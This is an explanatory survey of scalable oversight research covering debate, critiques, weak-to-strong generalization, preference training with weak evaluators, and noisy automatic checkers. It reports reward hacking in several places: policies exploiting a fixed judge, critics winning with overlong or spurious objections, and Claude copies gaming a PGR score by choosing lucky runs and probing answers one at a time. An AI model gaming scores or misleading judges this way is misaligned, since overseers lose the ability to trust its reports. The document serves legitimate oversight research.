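Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to judge. Leike describes an experiment with three models on school mathematics problems. One model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small checking model, and another for wrong solutions that convinced it. The small model learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. To earn rewards, the first model had to write correct solutions that a weak judge could follow.

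This carried over to human judges, who had 45 seconds per solution and became faster and more accurate as the training went on. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, the judges became less accurate. So even an exact reward for correctness can make a model harder to supervise, because the reward doesn't depend on how clear the explanations are.

However, the clearer model solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike thinks the mistake was making the model work out its answers in the text the checker had to read, and suggests letting it work privately first and then write a clear solution. The method also needs known answers during training, so on tasks without them, developers would have to hope that the model still writes clearly.

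### How debate works

A critique can be wrong, and a judge who can't check the original answer may be unable to check the critique either. In debate, a second model has an incentive to expose such mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, which the models could read but the judges could not.

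Each debate began with a question and two possible answers. The researchers assigned a different answer to each of two copies of the same model. In each of three rounds, both debaters could see the arguments from earlier rounds, and they wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge then read the transcript and picked an answer.

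For comparison, other judges consulted a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judges could question the adviser but were not told whether its answer was right. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which a model argues for its own answer and nobody argues against it.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
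| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89% of similar questions correctly. The human judges came close to that without seeing the text, although Khan and colleagues expect readers to do better than 89% on the clearer questions they selected. Accuracy rose to 94% on the verdicts that judges were at least 75% sure of, which were about two-thirds of the total. A developer could train on those verdicts and send the rest to someone with more time.

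When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. They did this by having each model write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to choose the most convincing. The same treatment made judges with a single adviser less accurate. Their accuracy is

½ · [P(convinced by a right adviser) + 1 − P(convinced by a wrong adviser)].

Suppose a judge is equally likely to hear from a right adviser or a wrong one. If right advisers persuade the judge 90% of the time and wrong ones 40%, the judge is right 75% of the time. If both become more persuasive and these rates rise to 95% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 62.5%. If advisers always succeeded, the judge would do no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues suggest that wrong advisers gained more because the models were already good at defending correct answers and had more room to improve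 at defending incorrect ones. In a debate, however, better arguments helped the debater with the right answer more, because it could quote the story against its opponent.

Most of the remaining human errors happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

These results depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, much as Wen and colleagues' model invented statistics, and the judge would have no way to tell. The debaters had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to make models honest, so the experiment does not show how well debate would work with models that try to deceive.

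### When the judge cannot follow the argument

Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story, but they could understand everything the debaters wrote about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead studied judges who lacked expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with no hidden text to settle the question. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

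Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. So debate helped people give up mistaken beliefs, but they still chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

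A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the ways of combining language-model judges brought a significant improvement, even with more judges. The models may have made the same errors, which would explain this result, but the experiment does not prove that they did. When similar models discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in more diverse groups.

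Debate also had mixed effects on individual model judges. In the version without prompted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests with code and logic problems. Debate beat a single adviser only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairs of models met both conditions and improved. In the other two, the judges checked much less once a critic joined, and debate made no difference. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so one independent critique gave most of the improvement with less computation.

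Weak judges may also do better if the advisers try to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. For one pair of advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate on average with this procedure than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find an agreed answer easier to check. But two advisers who share a mistake may well agree on it.

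*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised model grows. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger model, and rates each model's general ability on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% when the task was to find hidden flaws in code. Both rates fell further when the supervised model was stronger. These estimates extend trends from particular games, so they are weaker evidence than a direct test, but they suggest that no form of help works across every gap.

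### Training on assisted judgements

Better verdicts help training only if they stay reliable once a model starts to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not change during training and never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

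In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on it. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and argued against the solution before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solution's writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

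Without a critic, the solutions' accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with summaries under heavy training against a fixed reward model. The judge's verdicts also matched the answer key less and less. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent this, because the judge made the same kinds of mistake each time. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

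Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic. On problems held back for testing, the best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model trained directly on the answer key. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. Both versions outperformed the judge, which could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, but only debate kept its gains as training went on. Keeping those gains matters more to a developer than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

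The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but another round of debate, in which the writer answered the critic, made up for this. More help could therefore compensate for a larger gap between the model and the judge, at least within the range that Kenton and colleagues tried.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge, because the critic gets more reward when the judge rejects a correct solution. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, since the judge favoured longer text. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short critique may leave out something the judge needs. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026),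 in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In these experiments a model was the judge, and its weaknesses may differ from a person's. To find out whether assistance lets models trained on human feedback improve further, researchers would need to collect human judgements with and without help, train a model on each set, and compare the models on tasks with known answers. McAleese and colleagues describe much the same comparison as the ideal test of their critics but considered it too expensive to run.

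## Strong models taught by weaker ones

Critiques and debate aim to improve the labels that a model trains on. Researchers can also keep imperfect labels and test whether a more capable model trained on them outperforms the labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to prepare for a time when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable model.

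### A small teacher and a large student

For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled new examples, some incorrectly. They trained a larger base model, the student, only on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

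Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the model trained on correct labels.

PGR is a ratio, so it has to be read alongside the scores. If the teacher scores 78% and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.5, though the one-point gain might be luck. A PGR of 1 means only that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, which may still be poorly.

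### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and the tone of a text. Students nearly always beat their teachers. Even with very weak teachers, they recovered more than a fifth of the gap. Larger students recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half.

In the chess task, the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from Lichess. When the teacher was not much smaller than the student, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest teachers, it recovered almost nothing, and making the student larger reduced the share it recovered.

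Students did worst at reward modelling, where they learned from a teacher's guesses about which of several ChatGPT replies people had preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size. Because RLHF depends on reward models, Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

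"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested several methods for helping a strong model outperform its weaker teacher, and none worked on every task. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models in which each one taught a slightly larger one. The chain made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Reward models improved when the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without being told which replies people had preferred. This closed roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

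The largest improvement came from an added "confidence loss", which rewards the student for keeping its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. Suppose the teacher labels a statement false, but the student gives "true" the higher probability. Ordinary training pushes that probability towards zero. If the student's own answer counts for three-quarters of the loss and the teacher's label for a quarter, the loss is lowest when the probability of "true" is 75%, so the student keeps its answer. The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

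The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing predictions without adding information about the task, so it helps only if those predictions are better than the teacher's labels. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on a few datasets it lowered accuracy.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large base model that has read millions of reviews can probably already tell whether a reviewer liked a film. The teacher's labels only have to indicate that the question is about the reviewer's opinion, and labels that are right 70% of the time may be enough for that. The teacher's mistakes come from the limits of a small network, and the large model may have no simple way to represent the pattern they follow, so it learns to answer correctly more readily than it learns to copy the mistakes.

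Several of Burns and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although a larger network has more capacity to memorise them. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they already had the ability before fine-tuning.

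The researchers also used correct labels to train linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the student's internal activity. A probe was right 72% of the time before the student had any fine-tuning, and 78% of the time after the student had trained on the teacher's faulty labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on faulty labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activity, even where its own output was wrong.

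But the student does learn some of the teacher's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling. A developer who has only the teacher's labels can't identify the peak, because the student's agreement with those labels keeps improving. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

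A model can become more accurate than the labels it trains on, even when their errors are systematic, because it draws on what it learned in pretraining and fits the labels imperfectly.

### A theorem about disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a theorem for models that predict numbers. If error and disagreement are both average squared differences, then under certain assumptions

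student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

In other words, the student gains at least as much accuracy as the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher's labels.

For example, suppose two patients have the same condition, and the correct risk score for both is 50. The teacher gives them 60 and 44. The student represents the two patients in the same way, so it must give them the same score, and 52 is the closest it can get to the teacher's labels. The teacher's mean squared error is (10² + 6²)/2 = 68, and the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher is (8² + 8²)/2 = 64. The student's error is 2² = 4, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement. If the teacher had given both patients 60, the student would also have given both 60, so there would have been no disagreement and no improvement over the teacher.

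One of the theorem's three assumptions is that the student can produce the correct scores. If the correct scores had been 60 and 44, the teacher would have been right, and the student would still have given both patients 52. The disagreement would again be 64, but the student's error would now be larger than the teacher's by that amount.

The theorem also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the student can also learn the average of any two of them. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts every layer. Finally, the student has to find the function in this set that best fits the teacher's labels across all cases. The proof treats functions as points in space. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher, the truth is another point in the set, and the inequality follows from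 a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

Charikar and colleagues relax two of the assumptions in a further theorem, which covers students that can only approximate the truth and that see a limited number of examples, but its guarantee is weaker. The part of the shortfall due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, which covers tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They also replace the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models. This adds an error that approaches zero as the number of models grows.

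In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial and real data, the student's gain closely matched its disagreement with the teacher. This is attractive for developers because they can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers. But they can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student is like the one that gave 52 to two patients who should both have had 50, or the one that gave 52 to two patients who should have had 60 and 44.

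### Errors that a student copies

The main objection to these results is that the teacher's errors may have been unusually hard to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this themselves with science questions. They gave the teacher only some of the internal features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student improved very little on its teacher. When they swapped the teacher's labels for equally accurate ones with random mistakes, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They also added random mistakes to a limited teacher's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the original labels, so it had removed the random error and kept the systematic error.

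In an extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question stating the teacher's answer. On average, the students recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and less than 5% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original questions.

Human errors may be closer to this extreme than a small model's errors are. Language models learn from text written by people, so they are good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. The chess network Maia, for instance, often predicts the exact blunder a weak player will make. GPT-4 got no comparable practice at predicting small models' answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, and suggest checking with human supervisors who know much less than the model, such as eight-year-olds.

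Another objection is that the student may have already learned the skill during pretraining. The internet contains many science questions with correct answers, written by people who know more than the small teacher. A student that surpasses its teacher on such questions may only be recalling what those people wrote. A future model could not learn superhuman skills in the same way, because no texts by superhuman authors exist.

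To test this, Burns and colleagues used image classification. The teacher was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the student was DINO, a network that had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. The student classified 64.2% correctly after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. The student can therefore surpass its teacher without having seen anyone else perform the task, at least in image recognition.

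A human supervisor may also label easy cases reliably but be unable to label hard ones. Burns and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or above, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models generalised better from easy examples, though including harder examples usually raised their accuracy further. So even error-free labels can fail to bring out what a model could do on harder problems.

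### Preferences from a very small model

Burns and colleagues tested reward models by how often they predicted people's choices, but did not then train a language model with them. Tao and Li took that step in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better reply. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, on some of these human judgements and had it choose the better reply in each of the remaining pairs. They then trained student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on its choices, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and trained other copies of the same students on the same pairs with the original human labels.

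Tao and Li used a large reward model as the standard of quality. It scored replies from the students taught by OPT-125M as high as or higher than those from the students taught by people, and the same was true for summaries of Reddit posts. Larger teachers were hardly better. GPT-4, which had written instructions for judging but no training for the task, was sometimes a worse teacher than OPT-125M.

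This is surprising, because OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. But where the two disagreed, the large reward model agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. If the large model's judgments are taken as correct, the human labels were right only about 4.5 percentage points more often than OPT-125M's (0.394 × (0.557 − 0.443)). In one disagreement, a user asked which vegetables are healthiest. The human labeller preferred a reply that only asked the user to be more specific, while OPT-125M preferred one that recommended kale and broccoli.

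OPT-125M's mistakes also tended to be minor. When it agreed with the human label, the reply it chose scored 2.27 points higher than the other on average. When it disagreed, the reply it chose was only 0.36 points worse. It was reliable when one reply was clearly better, but not when the two were close.

However, OPT-125M had learned from tens of thousands of human judgements, or several thousand in the smallest version of the experiment. Its labels may have been good partly because training on many people's choices averages out individual mistakes. The study shows that a small model can extend human feedback cheaply, but not that the model can replace that feedback.

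The procedure also makes it hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed, because each student learned to imitate its teacher's preferred replies before the preference training. When Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the human label, its score still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 when they used all the pairs. The replies OPT-125M preferred in the contradicting pairs were slightly worse on average than the ones it rejected, so the comparisons can hardly explain the rise. A base model that hasn't been trained on conversation could improve a good deal by imitating almost any sensible reply. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare the two kinds of student, and it preferred each about half the time. But 100 prompts per comparison are too few to reliably distinguish a true win rate of 45% or 55% from 50%.

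### The difference between two weak answers

A comparison between two answers can be useful even if both are worse than the student's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training depends more on the difference in quality between the two answers, the delta, than on how good either answer is.

They first showed this by counting bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 per answer on average. After it learned to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. But after DPO taught it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1, and made almost every word a heading. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed. The model learned from the comparisons whether to use more or fewer headings, and it went much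 further in that direction than any answer in the data.

They then measured general ability as the average score on eight standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. In the first two rows of the table, both answers in each pair came from models weaker than the student. In the last row, the preferred answers were the student's own and the rejected ones came from the smaller Llama model.

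| Student and training pairs | Before training | Imitating the preferred answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, its own answers over Llama 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The students got worse when trained to imitate weak answers, but improved slightly when trained to prefer those answers to even weaker ones. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preference pairs in the last row, the score fell to 63.2.

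A larger experiment copied the training of Tülu 3, a leading open model with 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o pick the best ones at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every preferred answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, without having a model judge them. Across 11 tests, the resulting model did as well as Tülu 3. The preferred answers could not be much worse than the student's own, but above that level, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers mattered most.

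This may work because comparing two teachers cancels out the flaws they share. Suppose two teachers are equally overconfident, but one reasons a little better. A student that imitates the better teacher also learns its overconfidence. A student that learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the other's sees overconfidence in both, so the comparison encourages better reasoning but not more overconfidence. Geng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple classification method. In their setting, learning from the difference between two teachers can improve an already strong student, even if either teacher alone would mislead it.

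Comparing two answers can therefore cancel out a systematic error they share, but not one that is more common in the preferred answers. If the larger Qwen model had also flattered users more than the smaller one, the student would have learned to flatter. The feedback here was also better than the answers themselves. It relied on the knowledge that larger models in a family usually give better answers, which was correct on average.

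### Correcting the demonstrations instead

In other experiments, preference training with a weak evaluator produced almost no improvement. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used unreliable supervision in both stages of fine-tuning. A small model wrote the demonstrations for a larger one to imitate, and another version of the same small model compared the larger model's answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

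After imitation alone, the students outperformed the small model on every task, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but did much worse than they would have with correct demonstrations. Several rounds of DPO then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the students worse. This was mainly because of the small evaluator's comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with a perfect evaluator on the mathematics problems, DPO improved even a student that had learned from the faulty demonstrations.

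They attribute the failure to a conflict over how far training should move the student from its starting model. A student that has copied many mistakes must change a great deal to unlearn them, but the further it moves, the more it exploits the evaluator's errors, as happened to summarisation models trained too hard against their reward model. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model worked best. With unreliable comparisons, only a strong penalty gave any improvement, and it kept the student too close to the starting model to correct much.

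Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. In their method, iterative label refinement, the student writes an alternative to each demonstration, and the evaluator compares the two. The student's version replaces the original if the evaluator prefers it. They then train a new model on the revised demonstrations and repeat the process.

Even a mediocre evaluator can help. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, 70% of the student's alternatives are correct, and their errors are independent. Both are correct in 42% of cases, and only one is correct in 46%. If the evaluator picks the correct one in three-quarters of the cases where only one is correct, 76.5% of the revised demonstrations are correct, more than from either source alone. If it picks the correct one only 60% of the time, the figure is 69.6%, slightly below the 70% the researchers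 would get by accepting all the student's answers.

Label refinement improved the students more than DPO did in all four pairings of small and large models that Ye and colleagues tried. It also did better when people working under time limits wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. Each wrong choice adds at most one bad answer to the collection, and the new model may average it out. The new model can also differ greatly from the old one, because training doesn't penalize the difference. But if the evaluator always prefers the same kind of wrong answer, that kind will gradually take over the collection.

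### Why these results are compatible

The preference studies differ in where their pairs of answers came from. Geng and colleagues took the two answers from models of different ability, so one was better on average. Tao and Li used a fixed set of replies, many of which differed clearly in quality. Ye and colleagues drew both answers from the same student, so neither was better on average, and the choice between them depended entirely on an evaluator less capable than the student.

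If an evaluator is right with probability p and the answers in a pair differ in quality by g, the answer it prefers is better by (2p − 1) × g on average. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time about answers that differ by 2 points gives an average advantage of 1.6. If it is right 55% of the time about answers that differ by 0.2 points, the advantage is 0.02. In the second case, even a slight preference for longer answers could teach the student more about length than about quality.

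The evaluators were also trained differently. OPT-125M learned from human judgements of the same kind of replies that it later judged. Ye and colleagues' evaluator learned to tell correct demonstrations from a small model's poor attempts, but then judged the work of a larger model, whose mistakes may have looked different. Their mathematics and database tasks also had exact answers, whereas Tao and Li relied on another reward model and GPT-4 to judge results, and these may share some of the evaluator's preferences.

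These differences could explain the results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. A useful test would use DPO to train Ye and colleagues' student on pairs of answers from two weaker models of different sizes. If the student improved, the main problem would have been the choice of pairs, not the faulty demonstrations.

None of these studies shows preference training improving a model when the comparisons favor the worse answer on average, and Geng and colleagues' models got worse when trained on reversed pairs. The evaluator, or the rule that replaces it, has to be right more often than wrong about the differences that matter, but preference training doesn't require good answers or an evaluator that could write them.

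### Automated researchers in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the original problem to nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 and had them try to raise the PGR. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The copies of Claude devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

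Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They seemed to have recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the weak labels, on a kind of task where Burns and colleagues had usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

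Many of the methods used the student's knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each pair from the teacher's confidence and whether the student's prediction matched. It combined this estimate with the student's predictions to correct the labels, trained the student on them, and repeated the process with the improved student. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only half of the examples, favouring those whose internal representations in the student were close to those of other examples with the same label. Like the confidence loss, both methods rely on the student understanding the task well enough to expose the teacher's mistakes.

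The figure of 0.97 needs some caution because correct labels entered the process indirectly. The copies could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR score calculated from the correct answers. A developer with only a weak teacher would have no such score. Repeated scoring also allows luck to inflate the result. If a method's PGR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will typically score about 0.125 above the method's average. Some copies did select lucky runs. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that cheated.

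The better evidence comes from tasks that the copies had not worked on. The researchers applied the best method to judging solutions in mathematics and programming, adjusting its settings but not its design. It reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where the human researchers' best result was about half as high. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming. This method relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, and the student was much weaker at judging programs.

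The gains did not carry over to a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. They think the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had prompted it for only a one-letter choice, and suspect that letting it reason first might have elicited more of its knowledge. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective, but the technical account reports a PGR of 0.78 for it and 0.93 for another, so the trial may not have tested the best method.

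One trial of one method isn't enough to show whether such methods work on larger models. In a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude worked instead on training models to do better on public tests of faults such as deception. As of October 2026, the high scores for weak teachers therefore come from small models and research datasets, on tasks where the researchers had the correct answers and could use them to choose between methods.

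## Automatic checkers that make mistakes

A program that accepts or rejects answers can replace a weak teacher, but it makes mistakes too. A set of tests may pass code that fails on a case the tests don't cover, and a mathematics checker may reject 1/2 because its answer key has 0.5. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. They also cite tests of language models used as checkers, including GPT-4o, which accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Some of these mistakes only slow training, while others change what the model learns.

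### Learning from a noisy pass or fail

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a checker's errors lower a model's final accuracy or only delay it. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train models with a checker. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

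Rad and colleagues summarise the checker in one number:

J = P(accepts a correct answer) − P(accepts a wrong answer).

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts answers at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a problem is wrong, and let a be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. It then accepts a share q = a − Jp of all answers, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's adjustment, the average rewards are

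correct answers: (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong answers: −J(1 − p)/σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. To see how this gap changes the model, suppose a single parameter z determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^−z). An average training step changes z by −η · p(1 − p) · J/σ, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the model learns by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, so it learns little when nearly all its answers are of one kind. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

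dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, training has no average effect, and accuracy only drifts at random.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over and accuracy falls towards 0.

A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3. If half the model's answers are wrong, the checker accepts 55% of all answers, and the adjusted rewards average about +0.3 for correct answers and −0.3 for wrong ones. With a perfect checker, they would be +1 and −1. The model therefore learns about 30% as fast, but the equation predicts that it will eventually always answer correctly.

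Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a J of 0.5, meaning it accepts correct answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones, needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect checker. But their equation implies that the delay grows as the model improves. With a checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes about 4 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 8.5 times as many. When a perfect checker judges a model that is nearly always right, rejections are rare and GRPO penalizes each one heavily. The noisy checker still rejects 30% of correct answers, so rejections stay common and each one carries a smaller penalty.

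How often the model is right at the start also affects how fast it learns. Even with a perfect checker, a model that is right 1% of the time learns about 127 times more slowly than one that is right half the time, and a model that is never right does not learn at all. In a fuller version of the equation, which separates different kinds of correct and wrong answers, having more ways of being wrong also slows learning. A model with one way of being right and ten equally common ways of being wrong learns at 55% of the speed it would with one way of being wrong.

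### What the corrupted tests did

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the model's programs on each problem's tests and treated the results as correct, then changed some of them at random before using them as rewards, so the same wrong program could fail one time and pass the next. They trained five models at each setting for 1,410 steps and measured their accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these.

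| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matched the sign of J every time. The model still improved with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs, and with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. It improved less with the second, although both checkers had a J of 0.3. The equation predicts this difference for a model that is usually wrong, because σ differs between the two checkers. Every program the first checker accepted was correct, but only about one in six of those the second accepted at the start was.

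The prediction of full accuracy remains untested. All the curves with a positive J were still rising when training stopped, and the noisy ones were below the clean one. Noise that only delays learning could produce this pattern, but so could noise that permanently lowers accuracy. Even the clean run had reached only 20.8%. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

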